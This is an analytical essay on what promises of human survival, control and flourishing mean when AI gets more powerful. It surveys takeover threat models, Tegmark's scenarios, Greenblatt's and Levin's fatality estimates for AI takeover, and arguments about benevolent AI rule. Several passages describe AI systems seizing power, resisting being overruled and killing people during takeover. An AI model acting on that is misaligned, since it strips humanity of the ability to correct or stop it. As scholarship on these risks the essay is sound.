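AI could become very powerful without disempowering anyone. Gaining illegitimate power over other people always leaves them worse off, but gaining the power to *do* things can leave everyone better off. Bales gives the example of a researcher who gets rich by curing cancer and, in doing so, makes other people more able to live as they wish. An AI with a goal would mainly seek the power to do things.

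An AI might also want power over humans, to use our labour or to stop us from interfering. That would make sense only if its abilities fell in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to overpower us but weak enough that it still needed our work or feared our resistance. Force would also have to serve it better than trade, which is far from certain, because wars are costly and risky even for the winner.

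AI could disempower us outside the Goldilocks zone by using up resources that we need. That is likely only if some AI systems have very broad goals. A narrow goal, such as advising someone within the next minute on whether to buy a stock, takes few resources, but no amount would be enough for a broad goal such as making as much money as possible, with no limit on how or for how long.

Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. One claim he lists as uncertain is that some AI systems will pursue goals. That claim looks less speculative than it did in 2024. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed AI is an imminent concern. These signs don't settle whether such systems would have unlimited goals,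 or whether force would serve them better than trade.

His finding also applies only to takeovers, in which AI systems actively seize power, so it is no reason to feel reassured about the banks, whose systems do not do this.

### Setting and resetting goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing about losing control never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set realistic goals that wouldn't come about anyway and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever we do, and winning a lottery once isn't control, because the winner can't do it reliably.

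On their account, control requires four things:

- the ability to set goals and to change them later;
- a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbances the world produces;
- parts whose own goals don't pull against the goals of the whole.

Chin and colleagues use the ozone layer to show how the loop can work for humanity as a whole. We detected that the layer was thinning, decided collectively to ban the chemicals responsible, and enforced the bans well enough that the layer began to recover.

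Humanity is an odd thing to describe as in control, because nobody is in charge of it and it has no stated objectives. Its goals emerge from billions of people who argue, trade and imitate one another. Chin and colleagues therefore treat humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future.

On this definition, controlling AI is different from controlling our future. Humans might keep the ability to get what they want without directly controlling every AI system. They might also lose that ability without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupted enough of what they rely on. Chin and colleagues add that people and groups already lose some control because of AI systems far less capable than a superintelligence. A promise that nobody would lose any control would already be broken, so a Control commitment has to concern high-level goals.

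The definition is harder to apply to humanity than to a company, because it is unclear what humanity's goals are. Chin and colleagues allow observers to infer a group's goals from its behaviour. For example, they say the field of mathematics has the goal of discovering mathematical truths, although it never explicitly set that goal. If we inferred humanity's goals this way, humanity could hardly ever lose control, because whatever it ended up doing would look like its goal. In the lending example, we would have to conclude that humanity wanted companies without employees. Chin and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing the goals that emerge with the ideals people would choose.

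A more practical test is whether humans can *reset* goals, so that civilisation would change direction if most people changed their minds about where it should go. In the lending example it wouldn't, so humanity has lost control of something important, whatever its behaviour suggests about its goals.

Some sceptics reply that humanity never had control to lose. The recovery of the ozone layer is good evidence against this, but the world's many wars are evidence that our control is patchy. A promise to "keep" human control can't sensibly mean keeping complete control, which we have never had.

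### Partial loss and permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency by a number, H, from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong and effective influence). They describe H as an orientation rather than a calibrated scale, and they set no threshold below which humanity counts as disempowered. Nobody can say whether the world is now at 0.4 or 0.7, but the scale makes clear that control comes in degrees.

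They call disempowerment permanent only when humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term course and no realistic means of restoring it remains. The level of influence at a given time therefore has to be separated from the chance of keeping it or getting it back. Take some hazardous process F, such as decades of handing decisions to AI, and let Q be the probability that humanity keeps meaningful agency through it or regains it afterwards. Then

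P(permanent loss | F) = 1 − Q.

Suppose two worlds both have an H of 0.1, so people have equally little influence in each. In the first, universities still train people to run the power grid and the courts, and the AI systems obey a law that lets parliaments take back decisions. Q might be 0.8 there. In the second, nobody has those skills any more and the AI systems resist being overruled, so Q might be 0.05. The chance that the loss of influence is permanent would then be 20% in the first world and 95% in the second.

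A commitment that prohibits only permanent disempowerment is therefore quite weak. It permits two centuries of AI rule, provided that humans could realistically have ended it. Violations are also hard to prove because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. And people will disagree about what is realistic. For example, a revolution that would kill a billion people could in a sense restore human control, but not many people would choose it.

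Official definitions don't agree on whether losing control has to be permanent. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that the EU's Code of Practice doesn't require the loss to be irreversible, while several other definitions require that there be no clear way back. The report proposes grading events by how severe and how hard to stop they are. "Deviation" covers harm that is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with great effort, and "strict" loss of control covers outcomes as severe and permanent as human extinction. The report leaves out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain, so the grades don't settle how to classify a world in which everybody is alive and well but no human decides anything important.

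### Which humans have to be in control?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as AI operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Taken literally, this means AI controlled by just one person would still count as under control. This matters because *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could help concentrate almost all global power in a single country, a single company or even one person.

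A dictator whose AI systems obeyed every order could use them to fight wars, police the streets and collect taxes. Earlier dictators needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse an order or change sides, but this one wouldn't need them. The dictator could stop any system, overrule any decision and change the course of civilisation. Humans would therefore be in control on the weakest reading of the phrase, which requires only that some human be in control, even though more than eight billion people would have no say.

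Bales's three kinds of disempowerment help explain what has gone wrong. He defines disenfranchisement as a loss for humanity as a species, and says the whims of a single human dictator would still count as human influence. So humanity isn't disenfranchised under a dictator, but everyone except the dictator is dominated, and the dictator could incapacitate any of them at will. Sienicki and Sienicki's scale also leaves open how influence is distributed among people.

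If a dictator dies without an heir and the AI systems go on following their last orders, no human is in control any longer, and things could be worse than before. Someone might still prefer a human tyrant to an AI ruler because a human can feel pity, but the fact that a human will eventually die is a weaker reason.

Bales also remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control is different from a loss of democratic control. Few of the dictator's subjects would mourn the loss itself, though they might well fear what came next. This suggests that much of what people value in human control is having a share in it themselves.

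It is harder to say how widely humans must share control. If everyone had a veto, nobody could decide anything. Equal influence for everyone would be a large change from the present, so promising it would mean promising reform. A more workable requirement is that the people who decide answer to most of the others, who can effectively remove them. Even this would let today's majority bind everyone who comes later, for example by having AI enforce a constitution that nobody can amend. To prevent that, a commitment also has to protect humanity's ability to change its goals.

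### Control commitments from weakest to strongest

Each commitment below includes all the ones before it. The two weakest concern individual AI systems, so they fall short of a Control commitment, which concerns civilisation as a whole. People may still offer either one as a promise of "human control".

| What someone promises | What this newly excludes |
|---|---|
| Humans keep the legal right to stop or overrule any AI system | Laws that give an AI the final say |
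| Some human can actually stop or overrule every important AI system, and people can cope without it | The bank with no loan officers left; AI takeovers, including Tegmark's Zookeeper |
| At least one human can change the course of civilisation | The world of AI lending, where people control each system but not where the economy is heading |
| Those who set the course answer to most people, who can effectively remove them | A dictator with obedient AI; world rule by one company |
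| Every later generation can change the course again | A constitution that AI enforces and nobody can amend; Tegmark's Gatekeeper, with its permanent veto |
| All of this holds for everything that grows out of human civilisation, on Earth or elsewhere | Bales's case in which humans govern Earth and AI shapes the rest of the galaxy |

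## Whose flourishing is promised, and does it depend on survival or control?

People who promise "flourishing" may mean that human lives will go well, that the future will realise what humans value (such as knowledge, beauty and kindness), or that sentient beings of any kind will do well.

Only the promise about human lives requires humans to survive. A civilisation of AIs that kept making discoveries and composing music could realise much of what humans value after the last human had died. It would lack the human descendants that many people also value, but that counts as a failure only because people happen to value them.

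A promise that sentient beings will flourish could be kept without any humans. The economist Tyler Cowen asked the philosopher Peter Singer about aliens who might wipe us out and be happier on Earth than we are. Cowen said he didn't know any utilitarians who would fight on the aliens' side, and Singer replied that Cowen had just met one. A reader quotes the exchange in the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill.

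Promising that AI systems will flourish can also conflict with human control. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that the conditions that make AI wellbeing more likely also make an AI more autonomous and better able to control us. An AI built to be subordinate would be safer in that respect, but more likely to obey people with bad intentions.

A Flourishing commitment is, by default, a promise that human lives will go well. Whether it requires human control as well as survival depends on what makes a life go well.

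### Life under a Benevolent Dictator

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes wellbeing as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than good only as a means. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) treats wealth as a mere means because it is valuable only for what it brings. Control might also be only a means, or it might be part of a good life in itself. The three standard families of theory disagree on this, and Tegmark's Benevolent Dictator scenario is a good case for comparing them.

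In that scenario, an AI has worked out a subtle idea of human flourishing by studying our behaviour, brains and genes. Someone can spend a week learning physics in one of its themed sectors and the weekend at a party in another, without getting a hangover. The AI forbids violence, weapons, evading its surveillance and building a rival superintelligence. Each sector otherwise makes its own laws, but no human has any say in where humanity is going. In Conn's summary, everybody knows that the AI runs society and most people think this is a good thing. Of the others, some want more children than the AI allows, some resent the surveillance, and some find their lives hollow.

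Hedonists hold that what is best for someone is whatever makes their life happiest, so by their standard this world does very well. Control matters only through its effects on how people feel. The hollowness counts against the AI, but giving power back to humans is only one possible remedy. Van Belle suggests that a superintelligence could easily design mood enhancers, or offer people a virtual fantasy world that takes care of all their needs. If the mood enhancers worked, a hedonist would have no remaining objection to this world.

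Some economists treat control in the same way. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model what happens after an AI that can do all economically valuable work takes over. If humanity is certain to survive, they measure its welfare as

∫ e^(−ρt) u(C(t)) dt,

where C(t) is what people consume at time t, u is the benefit they get from it, and ρ is the rate at which the model discounts later benefits. Nothing in the formula depends on who makes the decisions. An AI with this goal would maximise exactly what a benevolent human planner would. The best outcome in the model, "cornucopia", is in fact an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold back growth.

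The model also shows how important control can be as a means. Growiec and Prettner assume that nobody can reverse a takeover. Let p₃ be the chance that the AI's goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ the chance that an AI with good goals can't correct them as circumstances change. The chance of doom after a takeover is then

p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄.

If p₃ were 0.1 and p₄ were 0.2, this would come to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The paper's general finding doesn't depend on these invented values. It is that a planner who cares only about consumption and survival would often prefer never to build such an AI if the risk of doom can't be cut to zero. The exception is when there is no limit to how much people can benefit from consuming more, in which case cornucopia could be good enough to justify the risk. So someone who doesn't value control for its own sake can still have a strong reason to keep it.

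Under desire theories, whether AI rule is good for someone depends on what that person wants. Derek Parfit, quoted in *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, defines the best thing for someone as what would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. A person who wants good company and long holidays, and doesn't care who runs the world, loses nothing under the Benevolent Dictator. But no sector can satisfy someone who wants humans to govern themselves, since even a sector with an elected council leaves the AI in charge of the planet. If ninety people in a hundred are content and ten badly want AI rule to end, total desire fulfilment may well be higher under the AI, but those ten have worse lives than their comfortable surroundings suggest.

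A survey couldn't settle whether control matters, because the AI would influence the answers. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines an AGI that offers people relief from the fatigue of making decisions. It ends up choosing their dinners, jobs, partners and votes, and they become "happy slaves". Their desires are satisfied, but partly because they have stopped wanting anything that the AI doesn't provide. For this reason, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that a superhuman AI isn't safe just because it serves what people want or consider good.

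A desire theorist can reply that the only desires that count are the ones people would have if they were well informed and nobody had manipulated them. That deals with an AI that sets out to engineer contentment. But people might grow up under AI rule, know all the facts and not mind, much as most of us don't mind that we can't grow our own food, and a desire theory implies that they are missing nothing.

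According to objective list theories, some things are good for us whether or not we want or enjoy them. Knowledge, friendship and autonomy are common candidates. If autonomy isn't on the list, control is again only a means. If it is, the kind of autonomy matters. *When Autonomy Breaks* argues that someone who loses autonomy can't determine what goals to pursue, and that their life loses its coherent meaning. This fits a person whose AI picks their spouse and career, but not the Benevolent Dictator's subjects so well, because they still run most of their own lives.

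They have lost a share in running civilisation, which is the subject of a Control commitment. Hardly anyone alive today noticeably influences the course of civilisation, and we wouldn't usually say that a nurse with a happy family and a job she loves is failing to flourish. But the nurse can vote, protest and argue with her neighbours about what the country should do, and she might reasonably think that belonging to a self-governing community is good in itself. Some philosophers would add that people who live at the mercy of a master are not free, even if the master is kind.

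Even so, a life can be good without everything on the list. Plenty of people live well without achieving anything remarkable. Human flourishing *requires* human control only if a share in self-government is on the list and no amount of the other goods can make up for its absence. That is a strong claim, and many people who value autonomy would probably say instead that the AI's subjects live well but could live better.

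An AI that acts on the wrong theory could do a lot of damage. One of Growiec and Prettner's failure modes is an AI whose goal leaves out part of what humans need. Suppose flourishing has two components that both use up resources, and the AI's goal includes only one. The AI will then devote as few resources as possible to the other. Their examples are things like fresh water and oxygen, but the same would apply to autonomy. An AI that aimed only to make people happy would leave decisions to them only where that made them happier.

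We don't know which theory of flourishing is true, and that uncertainty gives us a reason to value human control whichever one is. If humans can still change course, they can correct a mistake about what makes life good. Under an AI that nobody can overrule, they have to hope that it got the answer right or will correct itself.

### MacAskill's model of surviving and flourishing

MacAskill set out a simple model of the long-term future in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the essay whose readers argued about Singer's aliens. (Forethought is a research organisation.) He and Phil Trammell develop the model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). The expected value of the future is

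V = S × F,

where S is the chance of surviving this century and F is the expected value of the future if we do. The best future we could feasibly get scores 1.

MacAskill's illustrative figures are 0.8 for survival (S) and 0.1 for flourishing (F), which give a value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise the value to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Keeping S at 0.8 and raising F from 0.1 to 0.3 would raise it to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, a gain of 0.16. Both changes are increases of twenty percentage points, but the increase in flourishing adds eight times as much value.

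MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare proportional reductions in what is going wrong. They ask how much good it would do to remove 1% of the shortfall in F, and how much to remove 1% of the shortfall in S. The ratio is

S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S) = (0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2) = 36.

The figures they consider reasonable give ratios from 1.9 to 9,801, and they lean towards about 100. A range that wide mostly shows how sensitive the ratio is to two numbers that nobody knows.

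"Surviving" in this model is very different from what a Survival commitment requires. MacAskill and Trammell define it as nothing happening this century that locks us into a future worth almost nothing, meaning within 0.001 of zero. If a superintelligence with worthless goals took all power but kept every human alive, we would not have "survived", so some losses of control count as failures to survive. A pandemic that killed every human might still count as survival, because MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that some other species would eventually build a civilisation. An AI that disempowered us and then created something wonderful would also count as survival.

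"Flourishing" isn't a promise about human lives either, because they define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. The Benevolent Dictator could give every human a superb life and still score low if the rest of the galaxy were left empty. MacAskill compares our idea of utopia with Cockaigne, the medieval land of plenty where everybody stays young and has as much food and sex as they like. A medieval peasant might think that rich countries today had already got there, but we know they are far from perfect. A future that seems perfect to us could likewise be missing almost everything of value. That may be so, but a politician who promised voters "human flourishing" would be promising, at most, a life of plenty like the one in Cockaigne.

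### Objections to the model

In the LessWrong comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, Seth Herd objects that survival is much less likely than MacAskill supposes. He says that people who work on aligning superhuman AI grow more pessimistic the longer they think about it. MacAskill replies that his example already assumes a 20% risk, that his own estimate is only a little lower, and that the figure covers all the near-worthless futures as well as extinction. He accepts that the argument fails for anyone who thinks doom is very likely.

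Reaching that point takes extreme pessimism about survival, though. If F is 0.1, an extra percentage point of flourishing is worth more than an extra point of survival unless the risk of catastrophe is above 90%. The argument depends much more on F being low than on the risk being low. Someone who thinks that nearly any civilisation that survived would do almost as well as possible should put survival first. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue against that view in two further essays in the series.

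A commenter, JackM, points out that getting through this century isn't enough, because humanity could go extinct in the next one. MacAskill answers that this doesn't change how work on S compares with work on F. If the chance of lasting beyond 2100 is L, the value becomes L × S × F, so a low L reduces the value of both in the same proportion. He also thinks efforts to raise L, such as helping people make wiser decisions, look more like work on flourishing.

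Larks, another commenter, takes issue with an additional argument that MacAskill and Trammell make. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. If you then prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the odds are 38 to 2 that you live in the badly run world. The expected value of F in the world you saved is only

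0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%,

compared with 10% before you knew this. Larks replies that a dangerous world might be a good one, because competition causes much of the risk from AI but has also driven much of human progress. A world under a single all-powerful ruler might be more likely to survive and less likely to flourish. MacAskill largely accepts this account of the past but doubts that it tells us much about the future. Liberal societies did well partly because they were good at science and economic growth, and he thinks that after AGI this will no longer set them apart.

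Writers also disagree about which cause people neglect. MacAskill and Trammell expect survival to attract more effort as the danger becomes obvious, since most people badly want to live. They calculate that the United States as a whole would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed all its people, based on what Americans will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Rohin Shah objects that people often fail to act on their own long-term interests, for example by spending more on a local sports team than on research into ageing. MacAskill replies that dying within the next ten years is a much stronger motive. Shah's objection is a good one, because people won't pay to avoid a danger until they believe in it.

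The model is weakest on what anyone should do. MacAskill and Trammell say that if their case fails, it will probably be because flourishing is too hard to influence. They guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel out. Ben West, also in the comments, illustrates the difficulty with legal rights for digital beings, which might protect them from harm, but digital beings could soon outnumber humans so heavily that humans would lose power at once. MacAskill agrees that any particular attempt to promote flourishing might backfire.

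One might therefore prefer to secure survival now and leave flourishing to later generations. That is sensible as long as the way we secure survival leaves them free to improve things.

### Surviving and ruling, but living badly

JackM suggests that humanity could make itself safe through mass surveillance like that in *1984*, but that this might be a pretty bad world to live in. In Tegmark's scenario of the same name, the state also permanently bans the kinds of research that could lead to superintelligence.

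In MacAskill's model, such a state could easily do more harm than good. Even if it raised S from 0.8 to 0.99, the value of the future would fall if F dropped below 0.08 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.081. So near-certain survival would not be worth losing even a fifth of the little flourishing we could otherwise expect. This calculation concerns the whole future, but the theories of wellbeing also count against life in the world of 1984. People who are afraid of their neighbours aren't happy, they can't pursue many of the things they want, and they have little autonomy.

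A Survival commitment permits a society like the one in Orwell's *1984*. Nobody in that society can change the state's rules, so a Control commitment permits it only if control just requires that humans, not AI, do the ruling. A government could therefore claim that it had protected humanity from AI and kept humans in charge while nearly everyone lived in fear.

Conn's summary compares the farming society of Reversion to the Amish, which makes it sound gentler than it would be. Amish people can go to a hospital, or leave if they dislike the life, but Tegmark's farmers have no modern medicine and nowhere else to go. In most societies without modern medicine, perhaps half of all children died before adulthood. Some of the survivors might still have good lives, with close families, meaningful work and more say in their village than most of us have in our cities. An objective list theorist who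 valued community highly might even rate some of those lives above ours. But it would be hard to say that human lives in general were going well.

The villagers govern themselves, but they have little control over what happens to them. They can decide when to plant, but they can't stop a plague or detect an approaching asteroid. Tegmark's version of Reversion also breaks a strict Control commitment before any village exists, because an AI released the pandemic and destroyed the technology. If humanity had given up technology by a free vote, the villages might look exactly the same, and the commitment would permit them as long as later generations could change their minds.

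### Which commitment gives way?

Whether someone accepts such a world depends on which of their commitments are strict. The scores below are invented and measure how well human lives go on average, out of 100. Reversion here is the version that people voted for, and "control" is used loosely to mean that humans rule.

| Future | Do humans rule? | How well human lives go |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Utopia | Yes | 80 |
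| Benevolent Dictator | No | 90 |
| Reversion by vote | Yes | 20 |
| 1984 | Yes | 15 |

Someone who treats human control as a strict limit and flourishing as a goal to be weighed must reject the Benevolent Dictator, however good life there may be. Egalitarian Utopia is the best of the remaining futures, but Tegmark doubts that it would last. Without it, this person has to choose the farming villages at 20 over the AI's rule at 90, and has to tell parents whose child is dying of an infection that the cure would have required humanity to give up its independence.

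Now suppose that flourishing is a strict requirement and control is a goal to be weighed. No society can guarantee that every life goes well, so the requirement needs a minimum, say an average of 50. This rules out Reversion and 1984. Egalitarian Utopia ranks first if human control is worth more than ten points. If Egalitarian Utopia isn't available, only the Benevolent Dictator is left, and the person must accept permanent rule by an AI even if they think control is very valuable.

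If both commitments are strict, only Egalitarian Utopia is acceptable, and if it is impossible, no future on the list is acceptable. If neither is strict, the choice depends on how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Someone would have to value rule by humans at more than 75 points out of 100 to prefer 1984 to the Benevolent Dictator. That is a high value to place on human rule when the rulers are oppressive.

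MacAskill's focus on the value of the whole future leads him to question a usual argument against autocracy. He notes that we usually object to autocracy because the wrong person might end up in charge. But if value grows in proportion to resources, a real chance of a near-best outcome can be better than a guarantee of an acceptable one, so he doesn't think that risk is a great argument against autocracy outside our solar system. He still feels torn about centralised power, shares the usual presumption in favour of liberalism, and warns that some utopian movements of the twentieth century did extraordinary harm.

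For that reason, he would rather aim for what he calls "viatopia" than for any particular ideal society. In a viatopia, the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can thrive, many futures remain open, and major decisions are made thoughtfully. This aim is close to a Control commitment, but he values viatopia as a means to a better future, and its definition doesn't require the decision-makers to be human.

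As long as advanced AI is dangerous, it can be hard to tell someone who treats human control as a strict limit from someone who only weighs it against other goals. Growiec and Prettner's planner would often refuse to build an AI that might take over, and so would anyone with a strict Control commitment. If researchers found a way to remove all risk from a takeover, the planner would let the AI take over at once for the sake of growth. The person with the strict commitment would still refuse, but could no longer give safety as the reason.

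## Does being kept alive by a benevolent AI satisfy the commitments?

Custodial survival means that humans live on in the care of an AI that holds the decisive power. An AI might seize that power against its makers' wishes and then spare humans because it cares about them slightly. The main doubt in this case is whether humans would survive at all. Alternatively, people might build an AI to be benevolent, and it might look after them as they hoped. The doubt then is whether having a kind ruler is compatible with human control.

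### An AI that seizes power and cares a little

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people a takeover would kill. He means a takeover by AIs that seriously violate their developers' intentions and seize effectively all power, rather than buying it from humans in deals they mostly honour. He guesses that such a takeover would carry about a 25% chance of human extinction and would kill about 50% of the people now alive, on average across the possible outcomes. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

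"Extinction" here means that the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years. Greenblatt counts people as dead if the AI, without their consent, rewires their brains so thoroughly that they become someone very different, but not if they upload with informed consent. He would therefore count a world inhabited only by willing uploads as survival, even though *Homo sapiens* would be gone.

The biggest danger in his estimate is industrial expansion. An AI that wanted resources might build factories and power stations so fast that it boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for materials. Greenblatt puts extinction from this cause at 15%. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and 5% for the takeover itself, since killing most people might be the easiest way to win. That makes roughly 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects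 about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of deaths is

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%.

The estimate isn't higher because saving humans would take so few resources. The AI could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, then move everyone into them and continue expanding. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A delay that short would lose well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach across the universe. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

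A very weak motive might therefore be enough to save us. The AI might have picked one up in training, or it might expect aliens to pay for our survival. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance of some such motive and about a 20% chance that a small one would fail, which gives 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, or roughly 70%. A small motive could fail in three ways:

- The AI is impatient, so that even a month's delay costs it a lot by its own standards.
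- Several AIs are racing one another for resources, and any that stopped to save humans would lose a large share.
- The AI never gets round to it. Human organisations are bad at carrying out tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, and an AI might be too.

A small motive would also do little to protect people during the takeover itself, when killing them could decide who wins.

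### Would a cheap kindness be done?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI would not spare us just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. An AI that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would have to give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the light to keep Earth lit. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault wouldn't give someone that amount just because they asked.

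This analogy is weaker than it looks, because billions of people could ask Arnault for $77 and he couldn't pay them all, but there is only one humanity. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, Paul Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

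A better objection appears in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. A billionth of the reachable universe is still at least one galaxy's worth of matter, perhaps several, and an AI might have a use for every galaxy. If you value peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, you buy only peaches rather than giving 1% of your pantry to apples. An AI that slightly liked having humans around could likewise prefer to make something else with the galaxy.

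Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which an AI sets aside a small share of its resources for humans however rich it becomes. He says that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. But he concedes that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not keep humans alive. So the estimate depends on what AIs would want, and the fact that saving us would take few resources is much weaker evidence that they would do it than it first seems.

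Soares thinks making a superintelligence care about us even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He also doubts that an AI that cared slightly would preserve *us*. People who protect a wilderness often alter it to suit their own taste, and an AI that was fond of something like humans might replace us with improved imitations. Anyone who made a Survival commitment would then have to say whether the imitations were human.

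Greenblatt has since become somewhat less optimistic. He originally put the chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people at about 25%. In a later comment, he put the chance that it kills most people, or does something as bad to them, at about 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

On his original numbers, humans survive in three quarters of the takeovers. A Control commitment rules out every takeover, because AIs have seized effectively all power. A commitment to the survival of the species rules out only the quarter that end in extinction, plus any in which only uploads remain, so a government could keep that commitment even if an AI took over.

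A promise that everyone now alive will survive is much harder to keep than a promise that humanity will. If 35% of 8.2 billion people died, about 2.9 billion would be dead, but humanity would still have survived. The 35% is an average across possible takeovers, so we can't tell from it how many would kill nobody, since a few terrible ones could account for most of the deaths.

### A more polarised estimate

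John-Clark Levin, who responded to Greenblatt's notes in 2026, expects either relatively few people to die or nearly everyone. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also thinks few scenarios would end with about half of humanity dead. Airliner accidents follow a similar pattern, in that most kill nobody, and of those that kill anyone, roughly half kill everyone on board.

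Levin gives a 29% chance that humans go extinct or that a tiny fraction live on in something like a zoo. He gives 8% to a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to it killing fewer than 1%. None of these three figures is conditional on a takeover. Given a takeover, he puts expected deaths at around 89%, which sounds far worse than Greenblatt's 50%.

The 89% seems to come from treating the first two groups as the takeovers and leaving the 63% out. If the middle group loses half its people on average, the sum is

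(0.29 × 100% + 0.08 × 50%) ÷ (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 89%.

If Levin reached his figure that way, it excludes takeovers that kill hardly anyone. Greenblatt's includes them, so the two averages aren't comparable, and the gap between them exaggerates the disagreement. Levin's 89% is also poor evidence against custodial survival, because it leaves out the cases in which an AI takes charge and keeps nearly everyone alive. His 29% combines extinction with the zoo, so it doesn't show how likely he thinks the species is to survive.

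### Permanent disempowerment as the baseline

Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the forum LessWrong, thinks custodial survival is the most likely result of building AGI soon. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he predicts that humans will live well but never have more than a tiny share of the universe's resources. In the comments, he gives about 20% to extinction, 2% to humanity getting a significant part of the cosmos, and perhaps 1% to futures that warp humanity against its wishes. Most of the remaining 77% or so goes to futures where humans live comfortably but have no power. These figures don't assume a hostile takeover, since society might hand control to AIs gradually.

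His argument that we would live comfortably starts from factory farming. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of people getting something useful from them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no such reason to treat us badly. Once it had decided to keep us, it could run our part of the universe as well as possible with almost no extra resources. It would need to care about us only as much as we would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that we could save with almost no effort.

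A commenter responds to the hopeful comparison with octopuses by citing indigenous peoples and extinct species, which humans often failed to protect even when they could have. Nesov accepts that his argument fails without some minimal alignment, but thinks training on human writing may provide it.

He is less reassuring about who survives. By "the future of humanity" he means whatever minds and developments grow out of our civilisation, and he says that in the distant future these may include no biological humans. He also considers a stingy superintelligence that uploads no one, lets everybody die, and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives. He says this would kill the people now living but preserve the future of humanity. A Survival commitment rules this out if it covers the people now living. If it covers the species, the answer depends on whether a species that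 dies out and returns has "continued" to exist, and I doubt that most people who promise survival would say it had.

### Why a kind master is still a master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined computers taking control and said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that we should not want to be pets even if our owner is certain to be kind.

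His argument relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which belongs to the republican tradition. On this account, people are free only if nobody dominates them. One agent dominates another if it has

1. the capacity to interfere,
2. on an arbitrary basis,
3. in choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge those interests. The definition concerns what the powerful agent *could* do, so an owner who lets a dog run around the house still dominates the dog, because it can do so only for as long as the owner likes.

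Sparrow argues that a benevolent AI's interference would be arbitrary even if it interfered only for our good, because good intentions aren't a check on power. A democratic government can tax people without dominating them because it has to justify itself to them and they can vote it out if they aren't convinced. An AI might consult us about everything and do only what we asked, but we couldn't overthrow it if it stopped listening, so our safety would depend entirely on its benevolence.

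Sparrow thinks this would give people a strong incentive to flatter the AI, much as pets work to please whoever feeds them, and would make it hard for them to make plans without wondering how it might react. He allows that we should perhaps accept such a life in some circumstances, but only as the lesser evil.

Sparrow's argument is about freedom, whereas a Control commitment is about who has the deciding influence over civilisation. A dictator's subjects, for example, are dominated even though a human is in control. But the argument still shows why custodial survival can't be defended by saying that humans remain in control as long as the AI never overrules them. If the AI can overrule them at will, their decisions stand only because it allows them to.

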